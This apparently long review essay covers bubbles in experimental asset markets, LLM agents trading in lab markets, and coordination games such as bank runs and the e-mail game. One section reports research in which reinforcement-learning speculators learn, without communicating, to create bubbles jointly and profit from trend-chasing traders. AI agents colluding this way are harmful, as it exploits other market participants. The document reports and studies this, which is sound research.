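Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2013), in *To See is To Believe*, separated the two effects with 24 markets of ten people each, six markets per condition. The training consisted of 30 questions about the share's remaining dividends, half from a buyer's point of view and half from a seller's, all of which participants had to answer correctly. In one condition, everyone in the market was trained and knew that the others were too. In another, everyone in the market was trained but knew only that ten of the twenty people in the session were. A trader who assumed that the experimenters had formed the session's two markets at random would have expected about four of the nine others in their market to be trained.

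Mispricing in this table is the average absolute gap between price and fundamental value, as a percentage of average fundamental value. Overpricing is the same average, but gaps count as negative when the price is below fundamental value.

| Condition | Mispricing | Overpricing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone trained, and everyone knew it | 18.2% | −2.8% |
| Everyone trained, but nobody knew this about the others | 29.9% | 7.8% |
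| Nobody trained, with a wait while others trained | 33.1% | −4.4% |
| Nobody trained, with no wait | 37.5% | −9.6% |

Training that everyone knew about cut mispricing roughly in half compared with the two untrained groups combined (one-sided p = 0.027). Secret training reduced it much less, and that reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The two trained groups differed by 11.7 points, about two-thirds of the total improvement, so knowing about the others' training seems to have mattered more than the training itself.

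However, that difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.063), and the two-thirds figure depends on unusually low mispricing in the study's untrained markets. Cheung and colleagues note that other experiments found average mispricing of 41.4% and 59.9% in such markets. With those baselines, knowing that the others were trained would account for about 50% and 28% of the improvement, respectively.

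On average, prices in the untrained markets were below fundamental value (last column), because severe underpricing in some markets outweighed overpricing in others. The experiment therefore measures the causes of mispricing in general, not just of bubbles. Doubt about others can explain underpricing as well as bubbles, since a trader who expects others to undervalue a share has a reason to wait before buying it.

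### Replacing the other traders with computers

*It is Not Just Confusion! Strategic Uncertainty in An Experimental Asset Market* (Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa, 2017) took the opposite approach by removing the other people from some markets. In those markets, one student traded with five computer programs that always offered to buy and sell at fundamental value. In the rest, six students traded with each other. The students knew which kind of market they were in and exactly how the programs traded. The share paid a fixed dividend of 12 in each of ten periods, so its fundamental value fell from 120 to 12.

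Akiyama and colleagues compared the price forecasts that 173 students made for all ten periods before trading began. Comparing actual prices would have revealed little, because the programs kept prices in their markets close to fundamental value. A student who understands the share should forecast its fundamental value when the other traders are programs, so any error there is a sign of confusion. Additional error in the all-human markets reflects uncertainty about what the other people will do.

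| | Median forecast error with five other people | Median forecast error with five programs | Share of error due to confusion | Share due to uncertainty about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 58.3% | 31.5% | 54% | 46% |
| Students with top reasoning scores | 57.0% | 18.3% | 32% | 68% |

The reasoning scores come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the all-human markets, high and low scorers' forecasts were about equally far from fundamental value. Top scorers' forecasts were much more accurate when they faced programs, while the other students' forecasts did not improve significantly. The better reasoners were less confused, but their forecasts were no more accurate among people, apparently because they expected others to be confused.

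The comparison may overstate the role of uncertainty about others. To describe the programs, the experimenters had to say that each one bids the share's remaining value, which strongly hints at what the share is worth. Fehr and Tyran's experiment with computer opponents had a similar problem. In this study, the hint could have reduced the students' own confusion, and strong reasoners may have used it better. The study also measures forecasts before trading, and forecast errors need not produce equally large price errors.

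### A game with a worthless asset

In an ordinary laboratory market, it is hard to tell how many levels of belief a trader needs to conclude that a price is too high. Moinas and Pouget (2013), in *The Bubble Game*, designed a simpler market where these levels can be counted. Three traders in turn get the chance to buy an asset that everyone knows is worthless. The first price is a random power of 10, and each later price is ten times the one before. Traders see only the price they are offered, which gives them a clue to their position in the sequence. Each trader has €1 to put toward the purchase, and the experimenter pays the rest. A trader who buys and resells ends up with €10, one who buys but can't resell gets nothing, and one who declines keeps the €1.

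If there is a highest possible price, a trader who sees it knows nobody is left to sell to and should refuse to buy. The trader before should expect this and refuse too, and so on back to the lowest price. But even slight doubt can break this chain, because a risk-neutral trader who is certain not to be last should buy whenever the next trader has more than a 10% chance of buying.

Moinas and Pouget had 234 business students play the game once each. Of the 29 who knew they were last, three (10.3%) bought anyway. A trader who knew they were next to last would therefore have made a tiny profit on average by buying, getting back €1.03 for each €1 spent. Speculation in that position can be a correct response to other people's actual mistakes. Students were also more likely to buy the further they were from the highest price, even when their chance of being last was the same. So a few mistakes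 at the end can support much more buying earlier.

In a fourth version there was no highest price, so no trader who saw a price of 100 or more could be sure of being last. Buying is then rational if all the others buy. Zheng's proof does not apply here because it requires a finite number of possible situations, which puts an upper limit on the price. Every student who was certain not to be last bought, compared with 77% of such students when there was a limit. At prices of 100 or more, the chance of being last was 4/7, so buying would have returned €4.29 on average if everyone else bought, but only 54% of students bought at those prices. People can evidently speculate too little as well as too much, perhaps because they dislike risk or expect others to hold back.

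Moinas and Pouget also compared theories of the students' reasoning. The cognitive hierarchy model, in which players underestimate how far others reason, fit the results less well overall than quantal response equilibrium. In the latter, people make mistakes, though less often when the mistakes are expensive, and correctly expect others to do the same. This suggests that the students had good reason to doubt one another. But the simplest version of quantal response equilibrium, fitted to all the results, predicts that 43% of traders who know they are last will buy. Only 10% did, so the model fits poorly on the mistake that the chain of speculation depends on.

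### Expecting algorithms in the market

If doubts about other people feed bubbles, people who expect to trade with algorithms may speculate less. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, found clearly smaller bubbles when participants expected algorithmic traders. The researchers changed only this expectation, so the algorithms' own trades cannot explain the difference. Participants may have trusted algorithms to price the asset correctly. They may also have worried that a skilled opponent would exploit them, which would make them cautious even if they expected prices to be wrong.

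Expectations about an opponent's skill affect other games too. Cheung and colleagues describe a centipede game experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij in which students who moved first were ten times as likely to end the game immediately when facing a chess player as when facing another student.

However, not all later experiments that told participants robots might be trading have found better prices. People may also have good reason to doubt a robot that another person controls. In the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, participants could launch, stop and replace trading robots while also trading by hand. Bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets without robots, and early trading had sudden price spikes and crashes that did not occur with manual trading alone.

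### How much each cause explains

The two experiments that measure both causes suggest that confusion and doubt about others each account for roughly half of the mispricing in human markets. Akiyama and colleagues put the share due to uncertainty about others at 46%, and Cheung and colleagues' results imply anything from 28% to 68%, depending on the baseline. Given the small number of markets and the problems with both designs, the true share could plausibly be a third or two-thirds. It also seems to vary from person to person and to be largest among those who reason best.

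Any such split depends partly on how the error is attributed, because some agents' confusion gives the others reason to doubt them. In the earlier example with a slope of 2/3, sophisticated agents' responses to a few naive ones made up 60% of the average error. Training the naive agents would remove all of that error, but only if the others knew about the training. Cheung and colleagues' participants could all understand the share and still misprice it because they didn't know that the others had been trained too.

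Experience can reduce both confusion and doubt about others. When Akiyama and colleagues had the same six people repeat their market, prices moved close to fundamental value by the third round. By then, the participants had learned about both the share and each other. Moinas and Pouget's students, by contrast, kept speculating when they repeated the bubble game five times with different partners. The games differ in other ways, but meeting new partners each time gives people less chance to learn whom they can trust to reason well.

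## AI models as traders in experimental markets

Early experiments suggested that language models would trade more calmly than people. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, filled markets with 20 copies of one model and compared the prices with those in 19 human markets. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share paid 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, cash earned 5% interest, and after 30 periods the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so the fundamental value stayed at 14. This made the share easier to value than the one in the 1988 experiments, whose value declined over time.

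Each period, the agents submitted orders and price forecasts, and a single price cleared the market. They also wrote notes to themselves to carry their plans from one period to the next. The typical gap in this table is the square root of the average squared difference between the price and 14.

| Traders | Typical gap | Course of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to 14 throughout |
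| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to 14 throughout |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Well below 14, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a crash below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
| People | 20.7 | Large bubble |

All six models stayed much closer to 14 than people did, and Henning and colleagues describe the models' approach as generally "textbook-rational". By the study's own classification, however, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o priced the share rationally. Three others behaved more like people, though on a smaller scale, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was erratic.

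The researchers also ran three markets that each included four copies of all six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, while the third had a clear bubble with a lower peak than in the human markets. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such bubbles would occur. Good pricing also brought little profit in these markets. GPT-4o finished with 671 on average, compared with the roughly 674 that an agent could have expected without trading. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had underpriced the share when trading with its own copies, finished with 688.

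### Agents that ignore the crowd

A trader herds when it follows the market against its own information. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested four language models for herding. They used an experiment that other economists had run on 32 financial professionals. An asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and decides whether to buy, sell or abstain for each private signal it might get. The signal is right 70% of the time.

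In one version, everyone knows that all the traders have signals. The price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, so the best choice is always to follow one's own signal. The models did this in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%.

The other version adds uncertainty about whether there is any news. There is an 85% chance that nothing has happened, in which case the asset is worth 50 and all trades are noise. A trader who receives a signal knows that there is news, but the market maker who sets the price doesn't, so the price responds too weakly to informed trades. The models never herded and followed their signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals.

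Hansen and Lee count following one's own signal as rational, but in this version of the experiment it is sometimes a mistake. The 2026 version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* gives an example in which four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had abstained, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it planned to sell on a bad signal. This calculation left out the earlier trades. Taking them into account raises the asset's value to 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so the agent should have bought either way. The models could have profited by herding in 37% of their decisions, but they did not herd in any of them.

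When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximizing profit, the models herded profitably in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. Profitable herding depends on other traders having had good reasons for their trades. The unguided models mostly left other traders out of the calculation, so their independence doesn't show whether they trusted or doubted those traders.

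The 97% also depended on which colors stood for good and bad news. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, the models followed their signals in only 51% of decisions. In 25% they did the opposite, buying on bad news and selling on good.

### Newer models, mixed results

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a 20-period version of Henning and colleagues' market with 14 models they describe as frontier models. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 copies each of two models. The agents' forecasts relied heavily on recent price changes, and their trades followed their forecasts more closely than human investors' trades do. They also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost value, a familiar human bias.

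The agents had to write down their plans before trading. In markets with bubbles, these plans more often described chasing momentum or "riding the bubble", which suggests the agents were speculating on resale rather than confused about the share's value. Ouyang and Sui also found that prompts designed to suppress particular biases made bubbles smaller, while those that encouraged the biases made them larger. This shows that the agents' instructions affect prices, but not what the agents believed about each other without those prompts.

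Two studies from September 2026 have differing results. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models trade alongside a market maker and noise traders. As models replace noise traders, the price follows the fundamental value more closely for all three model families. However, random traders are easy to improve on, and the models had a fundamental value to guide their trades.

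*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studies LLM agents in a double auction, where buyers and sellers continuously post offers. Human traders in these auctions usually reach the competitive price, even though each knows only a small part of supply and demand. Markets of LLM agents converged less well than human ones, and behavior varied widely between model families.

### Fifteen models that forecast prices

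Saxena and colleagues found the widest range of behavior. They put LLM agents into the forecasting market of Hommes and colleagues, where higher forecasts raise the price and the fundamental value is 60. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three consecutive periods. A looser criterion, an average price above 120, classified the runs almost identically.

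For each of 15 models, the researchers first ran between 6 and 20 markets, each with six copies of that model. They call an agent biased if its forecasts differ systematically from the actual prices.

| Result | Models | Biased agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bubbles in every run | o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B | 22% to 95% |
| Bubbles in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B | 40% |
| No bubbles, but prices that missed 60 or fluctuated | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1, OLMO-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B, R1-Llama, R1-Qwen | 79% to 100% |
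| Prices at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash | 0% to 25% |

For the four models that always produced bubbles, the average peak price was between 810 and 954, close to the forecast limit of 1,000. Qwen3-14B came closest to human behavior overall. Its prices averaged 4.3 times the fundamental value, compared with 3.4 times in the human groups. But its bubbles formed in only 7 periods, compared with 16 for people, and deflated more slowly.

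Five models formed bubbles, seven formed none but mostly made biased forecasts, and three behaved much as rational expectations theory predicts. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 in every period.

### Why middling models formed bubbles

Saxena and colleagues explain the pattern by a model's capability and how aggressively it extends a trend. They measured capability with each model's scores on difficult exam questions, competition mathematics and scientific programming. To measure trend extension, they showed every model the same six prices, rising from 53.65 to 67.47, and asked for a forecast two periods ahead.

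The weakest models extended trends too cautiously to start a bubble. The strongest models divided the dividend by the interest rate to get the fundamental value, 60, and stuck to it. Models in between could fit an accelerating curve to past prices but rarely tied their forecasts to fundamental value. They produced bubbles if they also forecast aggressively.

Price swings in this market depend heavily on how aggressively agents extrapolate. Suppose the price rises from 60 to 61, and every agent forecasts by adding the latest change to the latest price. The price climbs to about 64 and then turns back towards 60. If the agents instead add the change twice, because they are forecasting two periods ahead, the price passes 300 eight periods later. Ordinary trend-following is therefore enough to cause a bubble, without any complex curve-fitting.

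The link between capability and bubbles is only a correlation across 15 models. The researchers also ran a direct test on Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. Under otherwise identical conditions, it formed bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 without. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the model to consider quadratic and exponential trends, bubbles appeared in 52% of 40 runs.

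More reasoning made this market less stable, apparently because it led the model to extrapolate more steeply. With reasoning switched off, 90% of the agents still made biased forecasts. The test can't show whether even more reasoning would have led Qwen3-14B to 60, where the strongest models ended up.

### Six different models in one market

Saxena and colleagues then ran a market 50 times with one copy each of Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think, R1-Llama, Gemma3-27B, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Only Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think form bubbles when trading among their own copies.

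| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with large price swings only in the first half | 30% |
| Bubble, with large price swings only in the second half | 12% |
| Bubble, with large price swings in both halves | 10% |
| No bubble, but noticeable price swings | 18% |
| No bubble and little movement | 30% |

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 runs, although the runs differed only in the randomness of the models' answers. With that randomness set much lower, 11 of 20 runs still produced bubbles. Some markets were calm for 25 periods before a bubble formed, so a calm history did not reliably predict what would follow.

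In some of these runs, the stronger models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, must have stopped forecasting 60. If both had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 660, even if the other four had forecast the maximum. Actual prices rose well above that.

To see how the stronger models adapt, the researchers placed each in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Agents could earn up to 1,300 points per period for a perfect forecast.

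| Sixth agent | Its average earnings | Average earnings of the five Qwen agents | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | not reported | not reported | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Both stronger models began by forecasting 60, found that this earned them little, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, first blending the trend with the fundamental value and later ignoring the fundamental value. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict what the other agents would forecast and based its own forecast on that.

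Gemini-3-Flash earned 38% more than the Qwen agents in its markets and made bubbles rise and fall faster. GPT-5 Mini slowed the bubbles but did not prevent them in any of its markets, and it earned 21% less than the Qwen agents there.

### Did the stronger models doubt the others?

Gemini-3-Flash could have adapted this way without doubting the other traders' rationality. It only needed to expect them to extrapolate price trends, and past prices were good evidence that they would. Extrapolating can be rational when others do it, so this expectation requires no judgment about how well the other traders reason.

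The timing also fits learning better than doubt, because the stronger models started at 60 and changed their forecasts only after the price moved. Before they saw any prices, the agents knew only that the first prices would probably be between 0 and 100. If an agent had thought that one in ten forecasters would naively guess 50 and that the rest would allow for this, its best first forecast would have been about 53, by the same formula that describes how a few naive agents shift the average. Either the stronger models' initial doubt was too small to change their forecasts, or they hadn't considered the other agents at all.

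Two controls would help separate these explanations. In the first, experimenters would replay the prices from one of these markets to the same model, but tell it that a fixed formula had generated them and that there were no other forecasters. If the model made the same forecasts, beliefs about other agents would not be needed to explain them. GPT-5 Mini might well do so, because its written explanations were mostly about the price series. Gemini-3-Flash's explanations suggest that its forecasts would change.

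The second control would measure doubt before the agents have anything to learn from, much as Akiyama and colleagues did with human traders. Experimenters would tell one group of agents that the other five are programs that always forecast 60, and tell a second group only that the others are AI models. A difference between the two groups' first forecasts would reveal uncertainty about what the other models will do. To isolate doubt about rationality, experimenters could tell a third group that the others are AI models that know the dividend and the interest rate, and have always chosen well in simpler tasks with known payoffs. If the third group's first forecasts were closer to 60 than the second group's, doubt about the others' reasoning would be a likely cause of the difference.

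### What the models already knew

The models' training data may have included descriptions of Hommes and colleagues' experiment. Saxena and colleagues checked by asking each model to identify the study from the experiment's instructions. GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash named the original paper, and Gemini-2.5-Flash described its main finding. None of the models reported that prices had come close to 1,000.

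All three models that kept prices at or near 60 recognized the experiment, so familiarity may have contributed to their stability. But familiarity was not enough, because o3 also recognized the experiment and formed a bubble in every run. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognizing it, which makes its resemblance to human forecasters more interesting.

Familiarity with the experiment is a bigger problem for interpreting Gemini-3-Flash's success. The model sometimes referred to the price equation, which is not in the instructions. Its advantage over the Qwen agents may come partly from already knowing how forecasts turn into prices, rather than from better reasoning about other agents. Rerunning the experiment with a different equation and a disguised story would show how much of the advantage remains without that knowledge.

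The rate of roughly one bubble in two runs also comes from one group of six models. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash never produced a bubble, while five copies of Qwen3-14B with one stronger model always did. Some number of trend-followers between these extremes may be enough to cause a bubble, but the study didn't vary the mix of models enough to find it.

### Speculators that create the trend

An agent in the forecasting market can only predict what trend-followers will do, but a trader with enough money can also lure them into trades. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) models a market with three groups: investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, arbitrageurs with limited funds who trade against mispricing, and a few large speculators who know what the asset is worth. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*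 (October 2026) attributes the research to Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, finance professors at the University of Pennsylvania.

Suppose the asset is worth $100. The speculators buy together and raise the price to $105, the trend-chasers push it up to $120, and the speculators sell to them. The speculators can also do the reverse, driving the price below $100 and buying back cheaply.

Such a scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion, for two reasons. Once the price reaches $120, each speculator would rather sell just before the others do, so they may all stop wanting to follow a plan that suited them at the start. It is also difficult to punish a speculator who breaks the plan, because the others have little to withhold if no large bubble forms. Dou shows that the scheme can still be an equilibrium.

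In simulations, the speculators are reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation at a European Central Bank forum, distinguishes "reactive Q-learning", which estimates the long-run profit from each action in each situation, from newer programs. The newer programs add a planning module that anticipates how today's trades will change the situations they face later. Without communicating, these programs learned to tie their trades to price movements, which kept their buying and selling in step. When trend-chasing was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and then profited from them.

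The bubble in this simulation depends on the speculators reliably predicting that the trend-chasers will follow, whereas Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders ride a bubble because they don't know when the others will sell. Being certain that other traders reason poorly can evidently be as destabilizing as doubt. However, the simulation gives the speculators an advantage by assuming that the trend-chasers never learn from their losses.

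An earlier study by Dou, Goldstein and a co-author shows that outcomes alone are poor evidence of how agents reason. Their simpler programs learned to trade less aggressively against each other, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. In markets with little noise, the programs did this by following rules triggered by price changes. In noisy markets, the same outcome came from a learning bias that made them give up on aggressive trading too early. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

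### Three types of trader, apart and together

Another study from October 2026, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues), is more reassuring about rational traders. The researchers trained three kinds of reinforcement-learning agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The rational type was rewarded for profit and penalized for volatility and frequent trading, the manipulator got a bonus for trading a lot, and the herd-follower got a bonus for following recent price movements.

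The herd-followers had the most frequent periods of heavy losses, but these were short. The manipulators had the fewest, but theirs lasted longest. The rational agents had the steadiest returns relative to risk. The study therefore argues for regulating specific behaviors instead of limiting volatility in general.

However, each agent traded alone on historical prices that its trades could not affect. This design leaves out interaction between agents, which is the only source of Dou and Goldstein's bubbles. The results also rest on one training run per configuration. In two of the three currencies, one version of the rational agent learned never to invest.

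In the follow-up paper *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) worked out mathematically what happens when the agents share a market. Herd-followers buy after every rise and sell after every fall. Profit-seeking agents can join them, bet against them or stay out. Betting against the herd always loses money on average, because the herd keeps pushing the price the same way and the model has no outside value to pull it back.

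Joining the herd is a strategic complement, meaning that it becomes more profitable as more agents join. In Aldridge's main example, an agent that joins alone earns 0.185 per trade, which is less than the 0.2 fee. If all the profit-seeking agents join, each earns 0.216, which is more than the fee. The share of these agents that learn to join therefore depends on the initial share. When 15% joined at first, the share fell to about 1%, but when 40% did, it rose to 98%. When nearly all agents followed the herd, the average run of falling prices lasted 3.6 periods, up from 2.6 with the herd-followers alone.

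How steady the rational agents are on their own thus does not predict how they will affect a market with herds, just as Gemini-3-Flash's perfect record among its own copies did not predict how it would behave among Qwen agents. Aldridge finds that market makers can restore stability if they are paid to take the other side of the herd's trades. But the market makers leave all at once when too much money is following the trend, and they return only after that amount has fallen far below the level at which they left.

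Ordinary measures of risk would not distinguish a market that herds from one that resists trends. Aldridge proves that two such markets can have the same volatility and trading volume, while runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the herding market and 1.2 in the other. The difference shows up only in whether one fall tends to follow another. Hourly data for the three cryptocurrencies show no significant tendency in either direction, so the herding effect remains a prediction.

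## Bank runs and other failures to coordinate

In Aldridge's simulated market, either nearly all the profit-seeking agents joined the herd or nearly none did, depending on how many had joined at the start. The stag hunt is the textbook game with two such outcomes. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both go for the stag if each expects the other to, and both chase hares if each expects the other to do that. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, though the hunters eat worse when they chase hares.

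Bank runs have the same structure. A bank lends money for years but lets its depositors withdraw at any time, so it must sell assets at a loss if too many want cash at once. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that such deposits insure people against a sudden need for money but have more than one equilibrium. In one, only people who need cash withdraw. In another, everyone withdraws because everyone else is doing so, and the run causes losses that the bank would otherwise have avoided.

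### How much confidence staying requires

Suppose a bank has two depositors, who receive these payoffs:

| | The other stays | The other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Withdraw | 1 | 1 |

A depositor who believes the other will stay with probability p expects 1.1p + 0.5(1 − p) from staying. This is at least 1 only if p is at least 5/6, or about 83%. A 17% chance that the other will withdraw is therefore enough to make a rational depositor withdraw. If both have this doubt, both withdraw, as each feared the other would.

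The amount of doubt about the other depositor's rationality needed to start a run depends on what an irrational depositor would do. If it would certainly withdraw, a 17% doubt is enough. If it would withdraw half the time, the doubt has to exceed 33%, and if it would leave its money in the bank, this kind of doubt makes staying safer. A depositor that is certain the other is rational can still withdraw because it thinks the other may have doubts of its own. A run can also happen without any doubt about rationality, because withdrawing is the rational response to an expected withdrawal. Staying and withdrawing therefore both remain possible equilibria under common knowledge of rationality.

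In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the best response to a player who is equally likely to choose either. Against such a player, staying pays 0.8 on average and withdrawing pays 1, so withdrawing is risk-dominant, even though both depositors would prefer that both stay. If a depositor left behind received 0.95 instead of 0.5, staying would require only 33% confidence that the other depositor will stay, so it would be risk-dominant.

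### Messages that never settle the matter

Two agents may still have doubts after confirming the facts to each other, as Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game shows. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) describes a version with two generals whose enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the enemy is weak and both attack, each gains 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 2. A general who doesn't attack gets 0, so attacking a weak enemy is worthwhile only if the general is more than two-thirds confident that the other will attack too.

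Only the first general learns how strong the enemy is. If it is weak, his computer sends a message to the second general's computer, which automatically confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of being lost. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the enemy is strong, the first general knows it and does not attack.
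2. If the second general has received nothing, he thinks it 99% likely that the enemy is strong, and does not attack.
3. If the first general has sent a message but received no reply, either his message or the reply was lost. The message had a 1% chance of being lost, while the reply had a 0.99% chance, because it could be lost only if the message arrived. He therefore thinks it 50.3% likely that the second general received nothing and will not attack. The chance of a joint attack is at most 49.7%, so he does not attack either.
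4. If the second general has received one message but no answer to his reply, he faces the same odds about that reply, and does not attack.

The same reasoning applies to every later message. When the enemy is weak, the computers send about a hundred messages on average, yet the generals never attack. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, a joint attack would be an equilibrium. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls this a "sharp discontinuity", because any finite number of levels of knowledge leads to a different prediction than common knowledge does.

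The argument depends on how much a general loses by attacking alone. If he lost 0.5 instead of 2, he would need only 33% confidence that the other would attack, and both could attack as soon as they knew that the enemy was weak. The two depositors need 83% confidence in each other, so confirming to each other that the bank is sound would not help them.

### How slight noise selects one outcome

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a similar effect in 1993 without any messages. In their model, now called a global game, each player sees the true payoffs with a small private error. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, give an example with two investors. Investing pays θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out pays 0. If both knew θ exactly, both investing and both staying out would be equilibria whenever θ was between 0 and 1. Instead, each sees θ plus an independent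 random error, and any value of θ is equally likely beforehand.

An investor with a signal below 0 expects to lose money whatever the other does, so it stays out. An investor with a signal just above 0 also stays out. Even if the other invests at every signal above 0, there is almost an even chance that the other's signal is below 0, so the expected loss from investing alone outweighs the tiny expected gain from θ. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, this reasoning rules out investing at any signal below 0.148.

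But each investor can now predict that the other will stay out at signals below 0.148, which rules out investing below 0.245. The next rounds raise this limit to 0.314 and 0.363, and it keeps rising towards 0.5. The same reasoning also works downwards towards 0.5 from signals above 1, where investing is always best. Both investors therefore invest above 0.5 and stay out below it. With a tenth of the noise, the first step reaches only 0.027, but the process still ends at 0.5.

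That cutoff is where investing becomes risk-dominant. Between 0 and 0.5, both investors would gain from investing together, but neither does. The same thing happens to the two depositors if an uncertain amount θ is added to the payoff from staying and each observes θ with slight noise. They stay only if θ is above 0.2, so a successful deposit would have to pay more than 1.3 instead of 1.1.

Real agents don't need to work through all these rounds. Morris and Shin point out that in games like this one, an agent can reach the same answer with a simple rule. It assumes that the share of other agents choosing a given action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and picks the action that is best under that assumption.

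Morris and Shin had used this approach in 1998 to model attacks on a currency with a fixed exchange rate. Suppose attacking costs each speculator 0.1 and brings in 0.3 if the currency falls, which happens if at least 60% of them attack. If every level of participation is equally likely, the attack has a 40% chance of succeeding, and the expected gain of 0.12 exceeds the cost, so they attack. If larger reserves raise the required share to 70%, the expected gain drops to 0.09 and they don't attack, so the reserves can deter them without the central bank spending any.

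*Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument about how doubt can spread across a network, with distance along a narrow path of connections replacing the number of messages.

### When near-certainty is enough

These results seem to conflict with Monderer and Samet's theorem that common p-belief can preserve coordination if p is close enough to 1. The two depositors, for example, have an equilibrium in which both stay if the payoffs are common p-belief for some p of at least 83%. The generals were almost certain of the enemy's weakness at dozens of levels, so it might seem that they should have been able to coordinate too.

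The results are consistent because agents can be nearly certain at many levels without having common p-belief. In the e-mail game, a general whose last message got no answer always thinks the message is slightly more likely to have been lost than received. With a 1% loss rate, the enemy's weakness is therefore never common p-belief for any p above 49.7%, however many messages arrive. As *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) explains, common belief approximates common knowledge in a way that finitely many levels of belief do not.

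Global games have the same gap. Suppose both investors see a signal of 0.4 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.006. Each is then at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that both are this sure, and so on for ten levels. But for any cutoff, an investor whose signal equals it thinks there is an even chance that the other's signal is lower. The investors therefore never have common p-belief, for any p above one-half, that θ exceeds a given number.

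A public announcement can do more to prevent a run than a hundred private confirmations. Suppose the bank broadcasts that it is sound, and each of two depositors has an independent 5% chance of missing the broadcast. A depositor who hears it is 95% sure that the other did too. The bank's soundness is then common 95%-belief whenever both hear it, and a depositor who keeps their money in after hearing it has an expected payoff of 1.07.

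Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proved in 1997 that if two players think an event is very likely beforehand, it will very probably be common p-belief for any p up to one-half. Coordination that needs no more than 50% confidence therefore survives any slight uncertainty about payoffs, but if it needs more, as the depositors do at 83%, it can collapse unless the relevant information is nearly public.

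### When doubting others' reasoning helps, and when it hurts

The players in these models are uncertain about payoffs or messages, but they trust each other's reasoning completely. Each further step of the argument relies on that trust, so doubt about the other player's rationality can stop the argument before it rules out coordination.

*Mutual Knowledge of Rationality in the Electronic Mail Game* (Takamiya and Tanaka, 2006) separates players' knowledge of the payoffs from their knowledge of each other's rationality. It assumes that the informed player chooses the safe action when the payoffs favor it. Rational players can then coordinate on the risky action only if they know the payoffs to more levels of "I know that you know" than they know each other's rationality. This is sometimes possible after enough messages if they know each other's rationality to only a few levels, but never if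 rationality is common knowledge.

Limited reasoning can have the same effect. Suppose a naive general attacks whenever he knows that the enemy is weak. A general who expects a naive partner attacks once he is sure that his partner knows. A general who expects his partner to reason that way may wait for another message. Strzalecki proves that, under fairly broad assumptions, some fixed number of messages is enough for players to coordinate no matter how many steps they reason. The result requires even the deepest reasoners to expect shallower partners, as in the cognitive hierarchy model.

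Strzalecki cites an experiment by Colin Camerer in which people did coordinate after a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, until they could no longer coordinate. Experience seems to have brought their behavior closer to what the theory predicts and made them worse off.

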